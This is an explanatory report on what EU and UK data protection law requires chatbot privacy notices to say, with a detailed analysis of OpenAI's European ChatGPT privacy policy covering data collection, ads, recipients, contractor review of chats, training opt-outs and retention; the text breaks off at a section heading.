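# How AI chatbot providers disclose their use of personal data, and how well users understand it

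## What must a chatbot's privacy policy tell people in the EU and UK?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a computer model to reply to requests typed in ordinary language. The companies that run them collect and store a great deal of information about their users, and some use it to build later models. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own copy after Brexit, the UK GDPR, and has since amended it. Both laws require companies that collect personal data to explain what they do with it. Chatbot providers do this mostly in a privacy policy, also called a privacy notice.

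### From a typed message to training data

Suppose a teacher in Cork tells a chatbot that her mother has just been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, and asks for help writing to her headteacher about shorter hours. Her message goes to the provider's servers, or to servers the provider rents from a cloud company. The model processes it along with the earlier conversation and drafts a letter. The provider then usually keeps the message and the draft in a log attached to her account, along with the time, her type of device and her IP address. Automatic filters may scan the log for abuse, and employees or contractors may read parts of it (human review). Some months later, the provider may copy the conversation into a dataset to train a new model.

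Nearly everything in that log is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An account number can be enough to identify the teacher, even without her name. The message also contains personal data about her mother and the headteacher, who may never have opened the chatbot. The mother's diagnosis is health data, which is subject to extra conditions under Article 9 GDPR. The provider might remove the teacher's name and account number before training, which makes the data "de-identified", but the GDPR still applies if someone could reasonably work out who the people are. A diagnosis, a school and a request for part-time work may be enough to do that.

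In law, "processing" means anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting them to deleting them. Retention is how long the provider keeps the data, including after the user presses delete. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it must explain this to people. For an ordinary consumer account, the controller is the chatbot company. If the teacher's school had bought the service for its staff, the school would usually be the controller and have to inform her, and the chatbot company would be a processor working on the school's instructions.

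### Informing people is not asking them

A controller may use personal data only if it has a legal basis, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. Three of these matter most for chatbots.

- Consent is a free, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement, which the person can withdraw at any time.
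- Contract covers whatever is necessary to deliver the service the person signed up for, such as running the teacher's message through the model.
- Legitimate interests requires no agreement. The company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh it (the balancing test). Those people can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for carrying on.

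Chatbot providers do not rely on consent for most of their processing of personal data. Contract is a natural legal basis for answering a message. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that providers already often rely on legitimate interests for training, although lawyers have disputed whether they may. So a user who ticks a box confirming that she has read the privacy policy has typically acknowledged receiving information, without agreeing to anything about her data.

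Article 5(1)(a) GDPR requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The fullest official guidance on transparency is the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (WP260, 2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection regulators. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in 2018 and endorsed the guidelines. Under them, the transparency duty applies whatever the legal basis for processing. A chatbot provider that trains on personal data therefore needs both a valid legal basis and a clear notice.

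A privacy notice arguably matters more when a provider relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, because no consent request alerts users to the training. They can object only if they find out about it, so Article 21 of the GDPR requires controllers to present the right to object clearly and separately from other information.

### What the provider owes its users: Article 13

Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, including what the teacher types and what the provider observes, such as her device type. The provider must give her the information when it obtains the data, which the Working Party interpreted as before sign-up for a free service. The Working Party's guidelines are not binding and predate ChatGPT by several years, but they indicate how much detail regulators expect under each heading.

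| What Article 13 requires | How specific the Working Party wanted it |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the controller, and its data protection officer if it has one | Identity visible at the first point of contact |
| Purposes and legal basis | Concrete enough that readers can tell what happens to which data |
| The legitimate interest, where that is the legal basis | The particular interest, with details of the balancing test at least on request |
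| Recipients, or categories of recipients | Usually their names; failing that, their type, sector and location |
| Transfers outside the EU, and the safeguards | The countries, the legal mechanism and where to find the document |
| Retention period, or the criteria for it | A period readers can work out for their own data; "as long as necessary" is not enough |
| Rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction, objection and portability, plus withdrawal of consent and complaint to a regulator | What each right involves, how to use it and its limits |

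The provider must also say whether the person has to supply the data and what happens if they refuse, and must explain any fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These requirements have little bearing on an ordinary request for help with a letter.

Article 13 does not require the controller to list the categories of data it collects, presumably because people are assumed to know what they have provided. That assumption makes more sense for a paper form than for a chatbot that records IP addresses and device details in the background. A provider that lists the data it collects is therefore doing more than Article 13 strictly requires.

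Under Article 13, a provider that collected conversations only to run the service must also inform users before it starts training on them. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)* makes the same point. The Commission is the regulator in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU headquarters. The Working Party wanted a reasonable gap between the announcement and the new use so that people have time to object, and a longer one the more intrusive or unexpected the use. It also regarded telling users to check the policy regularly for changes as insufficient and unfair. Significant changes call for an email, a pop-up or something similar that deals with nothing else.

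### People who never used the chatbot: Article 14

Developers also train models on text copied in bulk from the web, and much of it is about people who have no dealings with them. Article 14 covers personal data that a controller obtains from a source other than the person it is about. It requires largely the same information, plus the categories of data and their source. The controller must inform people within a reasonable period and at most within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on before then.

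Article 14 has exceptions that Article 13 lacks. The main one applies where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without it, a developer that had scraped a billion pages would have a month to inform everyone whose personal data appeared on them. A controller that relies on this exception must still protect people's interests, and it must always make the information public. The Working Party also expected it to weigh its own effort against the effect on people of not being informed, and to record that assessment.

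It is not entirely clear how far the exception covers commercial AI training. The Working Party thought that controllers should not routinely rely on it unless they process data for public archives, scientific or historical research, or statistics, and a commercial chatbot does not fit easily into any of these categories. But the Working Party also gave the example of a large hospital that asks every day patient for two next of kin. The hospital does not have to notify all those relatives, even though it collects their details every day and is not doing research or archiving. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule, and companies that scrape personal data could cite it to argue that they can rely on the exception too.

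It is also the closest parallel to the teacher's mother. Her daughter gave the chatbot her diagnosis, so Article 14 applies, and the company will generally have no way to contact her. In practice the public privacy policy also has to serve as her notice, which helps only if she thinks to look for it.

A controller that cannot tell where a given person's data came from may describe its sources in general terms. In the Working Party's reading, having used many sources does not justify a general description if tracing them is merely slow or burdensome. A developer that records the web address of each page it copies would struggle to argue that tracing is impossible.

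### Complete and concise at the same time

Article 12 requires this information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. The Working Party interpreted "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand it. For a chatbot open to the general public, that is someone without legal training. The Working Party suggested that controllers who are unsure whether their notices are intelligible test them on user panels.

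The Working Party faulted the sentence "We may use your personal data to develop new services" because readers cannot tell what the services are or how the data would help. A chatbot provider that says only that it uses content to improve its models makes nearly the same mistake. The Working Party also wanted controllers to avoid words such as "may", "might" and "often", or be ready to justify them. For complex, technical or unexpected processing, which seems clearly to include training on private conversations, it asked for a separate, unambiguous statement of the most important consequences for the person, in addition to the information listed in Article 13.

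The rules on what a privacy notice must contain are hard to reconcile with the rules on its style. Under Article 13, a company that uses data for eight purposes must give a legal basis for each. It may also share different data with different recipients for each purpose, and keep some logs for a month and others for years. Naming every recipient and retention period makes the notice more exact but also longer. The Working Party acknowledged an "inherent tension" here and left controllers to decide what to prioritise.

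Its main remedy was the layered notice. Instead of one long page, the provider shows a short first layer that links to fuller sections. The first layer should identify the controller, its purposes and the person's rights, together with whatever processing affects people most or could surprise them. For the teacher, that would put training and human review up front, ahead of cookies. The Working Party attached conditions, because layering can also bury things:

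- The first layer must give a clear overview and must not open onto a nest of pages that take several clicks to get through.
- The layers must not contradict one another.
- The whole of the information should also be available in one place or one complete document.
- In an app, the information should never be more than "two taps away".

It also recommended notices that appear when they become relevant and dashboards where people can see and change their settings. It mentioned a chatbot interface as a way to answer people's questions about their data.

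A layered notice lets most readers stop early while keeping the full details available to those who read on. It does not shorten the complete document, and it relies on the provider to choose honestly what goes in the top layer, which may be information the provider would rather not advertise. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 data protection authorities are checking compliance with Articles 12 to 14 during 2026.

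### Where UK law now differs

The UK's Article 13 still contains nearly the same list, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has changed parts of it, and the current UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) differs from the EU's in several places. The most visible change for chatbot users is that, under provisions that took effect in June 2026, a notice must mention the right to complain to the controller as well as to the regulator. The regulator is now the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner. UK notices must also refer to the UK's own rules on transfers abroad and automated decisions, so a provider that copies its EU policy word for word will get some details wrong.

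The change that could matter most is an exemption for research. The EU's Article 13 excuses a controller from informing people only if they already have the information, though national laws may limit the duty further. The UK now also excuses a controller from announcing a new purpose if that purpose is solely scientific or historical research, public-interest archiving or statistics, and if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The 2025 Act counts privately funded commercial work as scientific research if it can reasonably be described as scientific, so a provider might try to bring model development under the exemption. That would be hard to justify for account holders, because the provider has their email addresses and can show them a message when they next log in.

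The Act also added a seventh legal basis, recognised legitimate interests, which needs no balancing test. It covers a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, that does not include developing chatbots.

### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The EU text may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the institutions must still agree on a common text. Until then the existing articles apply.

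The Council's version includes a new Article 88bis, under which companies could develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen sees it mainly as writing existing practice into law. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would presume that companies' interests prevail. Rudl notes that people would keep the right to object, but noyb answers that this right exists anyway and adds no protection. The main question is whether companies would still have to carry out the balancing test case by case. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note to national delegations, the Council's presidency declined to pursue a separate AI article, partly because one might prejudge how companies should strike the balance, but the article was back by October.

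Article 88bis would strengthen the providers' legal basis and leave their duty to inform largely unchanged. A provider would still have to state the interest it relies on and point out the right to object. The reform would also relax Article 13, but for businesses much smaller than a company that stores millions of private conversations. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, applies the exemption to simple, direct relationships that involve little data, such as that between a craftsman and their clients.

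## What does OpenAI tell European ChatGPT users about collecting and sharing their data?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has one privacy policy for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EEA, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and another for everyone else. The *Europe privacy policy* (OpenAI, 2026) dates from 24 August and was still the published version in November. According to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), ChatGPT started showing ads in 31 European countries on 24 August too. Most of what OpenAI added to the policy after its June version concerns those ads.

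The policy covers consumer accounts, but not content that OpenAI handles for business customers, such as a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contracts with those customers govern that content.

### What OpenAI collects

OpenAI first lists the data users provide themselves. "Account information" covers a user's name, contact details, login, date of birth, payment details and transaction history. "User content" covers whatever the user puts into the service, including prompts, files, images, audio, video, messages to other users and data from connected services. OpenAI also keeps messages to its support staff, survey answers, and anything a user submits to prove their identity or age.

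Data from "connected services" can include the email, calendars and cloud files in accounts that a user links to Dots, an OpenAI assistant that works in the background. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다* that OpenAI opened Dots to paying consumers in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland on 2 December 2026 and launched a separate privacy centre for it the same day. Someone who reads only the August policy would not guess that an assistant might read their email between chats.

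OpenAI also records a good deal that nobody types:

- Log data: the IP address, the browser type and settings, and the date and time of each request.
- Usage data: which features a person uses, what they look at, their feedback on answers and whom they interact with.
- Device data: the device's name, operating system and identifiers.
- Location: a general area worked out from the IP address, or a precise position if the user chooses to share it.
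- Cookies, which OpenAI describes in a separate notice.

For people on the Free and Go plans, usage data now also includes their ads history and interests. Go is a paid plan but still shows ads.

A user can also upload her phone's address book. OpenAI checks which of her contacts already have accounts and tells her if any of the others sign up later. It therefore holds details of people who have never used its services, and its policy links to a help page about them. The policy gives two legal bases for this, a contract with the user and legitimate interests. A friend who never signed up has no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI can only rely on legitimate interests for that friend's data.

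OpenAI gets some data from other companies. Security partners send it information about fraud and abuse, and marketing vendors send it details of potential business customers. Advertisers and "other data partners" send information that helps it choose more relevant ads for Free and Go users. The only example OpenAI gives of this information is purchases from those advertisers. It also gathers publicly available material from the internet to develop its models.

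Some of the information from advertisers may be sensitive. Advertisers can put OpenAI's tracking code, known as a measurement pixel, on their websites. Zoltan's site tested American telehealth companies in 2026 and found the pixel sending OpenAI the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction. The test did not include European sites, where the law on tracking is stricter, but the European policy's wording would cover such a record.

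OpenAI lists at length the data it collects directly from people, although the law does not require this. Article 14 does require it to disclose the categories and source of data it obtains elsewhere, but for that data OpenAI names no partner and gives only one example.

### Purposes and legal bases

OpenAI's privacy policy gives its purposes for using personal data in two places. Section 2 lists eight purposes in fairly plain language. Seven sections later, a table with ten rows, three of them about ads, matches each purpose with the types of data OpenAI may use for it and one or more of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR.

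Some rows are simple. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to train and improve its models, for example. But about half the rows give two or three bases for a single purpose, because the purpose takes in several different activities. Two of them work like this:

| Purpose | Activity | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the service | Following Custom Instructions, a user's standing requests about how ChatGPT should reply | Contract |
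| | Suggesting topics that may interest the user | Legitimate interests |
| | Giving an experience suited to the user's age | Legal obligation, or legitimate interests if no specific law requires it |
| Complying with the law and protecting people | Keeping billing records | Legal obligation |
| | Analysing log data to find fraud and abuse | Legitimate interests |
| | Sending a safety alert about a teenager | Vital interests |

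The legal basis for processing data determines what a user can do about it. A user who dislikes the suggested topics can object to them. But the right to object does not apply to processing under a contract, so a user who no longer wants ChatGPT to follow her Custom Instructions has to delete them.

The column for data types is less useful. For personalisation, it lists eight types, from account information to cookies, without matching them to activities. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI uses her location to suggest topics, to estimate her age, or for neither. The column headings indicate only that the data and the legal basis depend on the processing activity. The Working Party wanted readers to know what happens to which data, and this table only partly meets that aim.

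Small edits to the table can also change people's rights without attracting much attention. In the June version, OpenAI's example of processing based on consent was marketing messages, and its example of legitimate interests was surveys. In August it removed the marketing example from consent and added "certain forms of marketing and communications" to legitimate interests. Both versions leave room for either basis, so OpenAI may not have changed its practice. But a user who reads the new text would conclude that OpenAI can send her some marketing without her consent. She can still stop it, because the GDPR gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing, and OpenAI lists that right.

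### Three ways to use ChatGPT without a Plus subscription

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to 89 countries by late October, according to Zoltan. Only the Free and Go plans carry them. The August policy distinguishes three situations for people on those plans:

| Mode | Data used to choose ads | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads, for users who agree to them | Past chats, the current chat, ads the user viewed or clicked, information from advertisers, account and device information | Consent |
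| Generic ads, for users who refuse personalised ads but do not choose the ad-free option | The current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Legitimate interests |
| Free use without ads | None described | None given |

OpenAI mentions the third mode only in a bracket in the row on generic ads, as a "free, no-ads option with additional limits", and does not say what the limits are. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) called this the most interesting of the three modes and the most thinly described. The option probably helps OpenAI legally, because consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely. Refusing personalised ads is easier when there is a free plan without ads than when the only alternative is a subscription. The limits affect how much easier it is, so users need to know what they are.

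The difference between generic and personalised ads was easy to miss in the news coverage. The summary of *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that OpenAI picks ads based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. The article itself adds "at least not yet" and explains that users will get a choice before personalised ads begin, after which ads can draw on their conversations. Cornelißen complained about the same simplification in other reports. The summary's claim is true of generic ads, but for personalised ads OpenAI gives the use of past chats as its first example. Digiday, a trade magazine for the media and advertising industries, reported that personalised ads also use memory.

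The summaries matched what European users saw at first. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reproduced OpenAI's August email to them, which included the sentence "To begin, ads will not be personalised." In early December, OpenAI's ads FAQ still described personalised ads as "not initially available" in the EEA and Switzerland, according to Zoltan, who did not mention the UK. So the policy already contains a consent row for personalised ads, which most of its readers cannot yet switch on. OpenAI signals this with phrases such as "to the extent it is available to you", but a reader in Berlin would have to look elsewhere to find out that personalised ads are not available there.

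Consent also covers only part of OpenAI's advertising. The company relies on legitimate interests to show generic ads, report to advertisers on how their ads perform, and assess the quality of its ads. For generic ads, it cites its own interest in making "powerful and safe AI accessible to everyone" and advertisers' interest in reaching likely customers. Cornelißen noted that European regulators and courts have repeatedly considered whether legitimate interests can be a legal basis for advertising, but that none had yet assessed OpenAI's use of them. Generic ads use far less data than the profiling in many of those disputes, but that data includes the current chat, which may be very private.

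### Who receives the data

OpenAI lists its recipients by category:

- Vendors and service providers, including companies that supply hosting, cloud services, customer support, safety services, email software, web analytics, payment processing, search, shopping, IT, and age or identity checks.
- Government authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties. OpenAI may share data with them to meet legal obligations, prevent fraud, protect people's safety or defend itself, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.
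- Affiliates, meaning companies under the same control as OpenAI.
- Other parties to a merger, reorganisation or bankruptcy, and their advisers.
- Administrators of a business account, who can see the content of its members' chats.
- Parents or guardians who have linked their account to a teenager's.
- Other users and outside partners with whom a person chooses to share something, such as shopping services. The partners' own privacy policies then apply.

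Some entries would probably surprise people. If the teacher in Cork opened a personal account with her school email address, OpenAI could tell the school about the account so that the school can add her to its business account. OpenAI's permission to contact the authorities also goes beyond answering court orders, and OpenAI uses it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported more than 200 referrals in that quarter but gave no baseline for judging the number.

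Advertisers are not on the list. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Zoltan noted one exception, which is that an advertiser can see messages a user chooses to send it through an ad.

OpenAI also advertises itself on other companies' sites, and says on a help page that it does this by sharing "a bit of information" with selected partners. It offers the page as a plainer account because "Privacy laws dictate how we describe these activities in our privacy policy". The US policy mentions these marketing partners, but the list of recipients in the European policy does not.

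OpenAI's policy names no vendors. Article 13 of the GDPR permits this, though the Working Party preferred that companies name them, or at least give their type, sector and location. OpenAI lists about a dozen types of vendor but no locations.

### Where the data goes and which company answers for it

OpenAI processes European users' data on servers outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The only country it names is the United States. The others are those where its affiliates, partners, vendors and service providers are located.

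The GDPR restricts such transfers, and OpenAI relies on two mechanisms to make them. The first is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission or the UK government that another country protects personal data well enough. For countries without one, OpenAI uses standard clauses approved by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. A UK addendum adapts these clauses to UK law. OpenAI does not specify which mechanism covers the United States or any other country. Users can email the company for a copy of the safeguards, which is a permitted way to provide them. The Working Party wanted notices to name the countries, but OpenAI's notice mostly leaves them out.

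The company responsible for a user's data, called the controller, depends on where the user lives. For users in the EEA and Switzerland, it is OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin. For people "anywhere else", it is OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco. That includes UK users, even though they read the same European policy. The UK GDPR still protects them, because it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. They complain to the UK regulator, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of OpenAI for the EU, has no authority over their cases.

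### The people who read conversations

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, a project known internally as Project Lily. The report, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI pays contractors to read conversations and rate the chatbot's replies.

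The reviewers do not see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of the user's memories, the details ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. A model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, but OpenAI warns in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI also acknowledged that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

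A lawyer could conclude from OpenAI's policy that outside workers might read conversations, but the relevant statements are in different places. In section 3, OpenAI states that vendors and service providers may "access, process, or store" personal data on its instructions. In the table, it states that it uses people's content to make its models more accurate if they have training enabled or give feedback. Most people would not connect the two, because the long list of vendors looks like a list of technical suppliers and includes nobody who grades answers. The row on improving the service does not mention human readers either. Elsewhere, OpenAI mentions "monitoring" content, but to prevent misuse.

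404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not reply before publication and later pointed to a help page. A help page can be one layer of a privacy notice, but surprising uses of data belong in the first layer, and people would be very surprised to learn that a stranger may read about their marriage or medical test results.

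OpenAI might also argue that contractors who do not know whose conversations they are reading have not received personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without mentioning Deloitte in its privacy notice. The Board argued that Deloitte could not identify the writers.

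The Court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for every recipient, but this did not settle whether the Board should have informed people. In Constantin's summary, the duty to inform arises before any transfer, and courts must judge it from the controller's point of view, not the recipient's. The Board could link the comments to their writers, so it had to tell the writers about the recipient when it collected the comments. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its wording on recipients matches that of Article 13.

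The ruling greatly weakens the argument about usernames in Project Lily. When OpenAI collects a conversation, it knows which account the conversation comes from, so it must inform the user about recipients even if the filter works perfectly. Constantin draws the same conclusion.

It is less clear that OpenAI has broken the rule. The Board left Deloitte out of its notice, whereas OpenAI does disclose a category that contractors could fall into, and the ruling does not settle how precise a category has to be. "Vendors and service providers" seems too vague a description of people who read private conversations, especially when the policy describes a dozen kinds of vendor that are more ordinary. A regulator could well agree, but the ruling does not require it to. UK courts are also free to depart from the judgment, because the Court of Justice gave it after Brexit.

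### A health question from Leeds

Suppose a woman in Leeds with a free account asks ChatGPT why her left hand goes numb at night, and mentions that she is 52, types all day and has diabetes. The data controller is OpenAI OpCo in San Francisco. It stores her message as user content, and it logs details of her phone and the IP address she uses, from which it can work out roughly where she is. OpenAI relies on its contract with her as the legal basis for using her data to produce an answer.

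For most messages that would be enough, but her diabetes is health data. Article 9 of both the UK and EU GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of its listed conditions applies, and a contract with the user is not among them. The most obvious condition to rely on is explicit consent. This normally takes an express statement, so OpenAI would have to ask for one rather than infer consent from her typing the question. The Working Party wanted notices to state the Article 9 condition as well as the legal basis. None of the ten rows in OpenAI's table does so, and none lists health data as a separate type, so she cannot learn from the table what allows OpenAI to process her diagnosis.

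OpenAI's hosting and cloud providers then store the message, and a safety vendor may scan it. If she has left training on, OpenAI may use it to improve later models. If the message reached a Project Lily reviewer, that person would not see her username but might see a summary of her memories that hints at where she lives. If she signed up with a work email address, her employer could learn that she has an account, though not what she asked.

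She should not see an ad next to the answer. According to Zoltan, OpenAI's ads FAQ rules out ads near chats about personal health, mental health or politics. The privacy policy does not include this promise, so she would have to find the FAQ to know about it. The next day she opens a new chat and asks which office chairs are good value. OpenAI can now show her a generic ad based on that chat, her location, the time of day and her device type, and it does not need her consent.

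But if OpenAI offers her personalised ads and she accepts, her past chats would help to choose them, and the table makes no exception for chats about health. The rule in the FAQ concerns where ads appear, so it may not stop yesterday's question about her hand from influencing today's ad for a chair or a keyboard. OpenAI may well filter out such conversations, but she could not tell that from the policy when deciding whether to agree.

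## What does OpenAI say about training on conversations, keeping them and deleting them?

OpenAI's privacy policy only outlines how the company handles training, storage and deletion, and many of the conditions are on help pages. A user who wants to know what will happen to a particular chat has to read both. The answer depends on her settings, which buttons she has pressed and, occasionally, a court order.

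### Training is on unless the user turns it off

OpenAI may use people's ChatGPT conversations to develop later models unless they opt out. According to its help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the training setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The page does not name Go here, but OpenAI says it normally trains on content from its services for individuals, which include Go. By default, it does not train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu and healthcare accounts, or from companies that build on its models. If a teacher wrote about her mother's diagnosis in her own account, OpenAI could use the conversation for training unless she had opted out, but it normally would not if she wrote it in an account her school had bought.

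OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on conversations, so it does not ask users for consent, but they can object. In its policy, it cites its own interest in improving its services and the interests of third parties and "broader society". For conversations about health, it would also need to meet a condition in Article 9 of the GDPR.

Someone who starts from the privacy policy reaches the opt-out in three steps:

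1. In section 2, below the list of purposes, OpenAI states that it may use people's content to train the models behind ChatGPT, and links to instructions for opting out.
2. In the help centre, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* offers two routes. One is a request in OpenAI's privacy portal labelled "do not train on my content". The other is a switch in ChatGPT, for which OpenAI refers readers to the data controls page.
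3. The data controls page gives the location of the switch. The user opens Settings, selects "Data controls", turns off "Improve the model for everyone" and presses "Done".

People who go straight to Settings will find the switch faster than those who read the help page first, but they may not know what it does, because its label mentions neither conversations nor training. In September 2026 OpenAI began adding a Privacy Center to ChatGPT, which explains the settings in one place and links to them.

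For signed-in users, the switch covers the whole account, on the web and on phones. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only to the browser they made it in, so they have to opt out again on every other device.

### What the opt-out does not cover

OpenAI promises not to train on "new conversations" after a user opts out. Opting out does not undo any training it has already done. The wording is less clear about earlier conversations that OpenAI has not yet put into a training dataset, but read literally, the promise does not cover them. A formal objection might, so a user who wants her older chats left out would do better to send OpenAI one as well as opt out.

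The exception for feedback is easier to miss. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Suppose the woman in Leeds has turned training off. She asks about her numb hand, mentions her diabetes, and 20 messages later gives a thumbs up to a tip about wrist splints. OpenAI may then train on what she said about her diabetes too.

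OpenAI mentions feedback in its policy, in the table row on improving its services, but doesn't explain there that one feedback click covers the whole conversation. It does explain this on the data controls page. OpenAI has also published a second version of its page on training, *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), dated 13 March, which has the same title as the help article but leaves out the feedback exception. Someone who read only that version would think the opt-out also covered conversations they gave feedback on.

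The data controls page lists some narrower limits:

- ChatGPT's voice mode has a separate control for sharing data for training.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has its own setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional material from a user's coding environment. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor a request in the privacy portal changes it.
- In sessions under Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users help with sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on content even when the switch is off. Its stated reason is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.
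- A parent's settings may prevent a teenager from changing the switch.

Archiving a chat, turning off memory or using "locked chats" does not stop training either, though these controls may look as if they would. OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN, in October (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

Opting out also reduces human review without ending it. On a help page about its consumer services, OpenAI gives four reasons why its staff or contractors may look at people's content: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. OpenAI describes human review much more plainly here than in its privacy policy. The page ends by asking users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which is hard to avoid for anyone asking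 about an illness.

### How long OpenAI keeps things

OpenAI sorts personal data into three retention classes:

| Class | Examples | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Kept until the user deletes it | Saved chats, memories, the account itself | No limit until the user acts, then removal within 30 days |
| Deleted automatically | Temporary Chats | Within 30 days |
| Kept longer for safety or legal reasons | Content from banned accounts, data under a legal demand, payment records, the record of a deletion request | As long as a legal duty lasts, or no stated period |

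OpenAI keeps ordinary chats for as long as the account exists, so a question asked in 2023 is still stored in 2026 unless the user has deleted it.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore it, and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already "de-identified" the chat and cut its link to the account, which it may do when the user allows training.

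The second exception matters more for most people, since training is on by default. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps these copies. It also does not say how soon after a conversation it makes them, so a user cannot know whether she has deleted a chat in time. The copy may still contain her story. In *Consumer privacy*, OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", so some may remain. It says in its policy that it will not try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. If her story still identifies her, she keeps the right to have the copy erased, but she would struggle to use it because OpenAI has removed the link it would need to find that copy.

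Deleting a chat also doesn't delete files that ChatGPT saved separately. If the woman in Leeds uploaded a letter from her doctor and it went into her Library, ChatGPT's file store, the letter stays there until she deletes it from the Library. OpenAI also lists memories as something to delete separately.

The Working Party wanted readers to be able to work out how long their own data would be kept. OpenAI's policy meets that standard reasonably well for chats but poorly for most other data. It sets no retention period for IP addresses, device details or the ads a person has clicked. For these, OpenAI says only that it keeps data as long as it needs to, and readers can't calculate a date from the factors it lists, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm if it leaked.

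### Temporary Chat

Temporary Chat keeps conversations out of a user's history. OpenAI does not train on them or create memories from them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A conversation can therefore remain on OpenAI's servers after it disappears from the user's view.

Until 27 August 2026, temporary chats could not use existing memories either. OpenAI now lets users choose a personalised temporary chat, which draws on their memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other apps). According to the release notes, temporary chats are unpersonalised by default, and users cannot change this once the conversation has started. Users can also save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology site, found both personalisation options on a free account in Germany two days after the announcement.

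OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that once a user saves a Temporary Chat, it follows the account's normal settings, even if it began unpersonalised. OpenAI may then use the chat for training if training is on, and ChatGPT may draw on it in later conversations if memory is on. The 30-day limit no longer applies, because OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. The privacy policy, which dates from three days before the change, says that OpenAI deletes Temporary Chats automatically within 30 days and doesn't mention saving.

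Whichever option the user picks, ChatGPT's safety features may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. And if a custom version of ChatGPT sends the user's data to another company, that company may keep it for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

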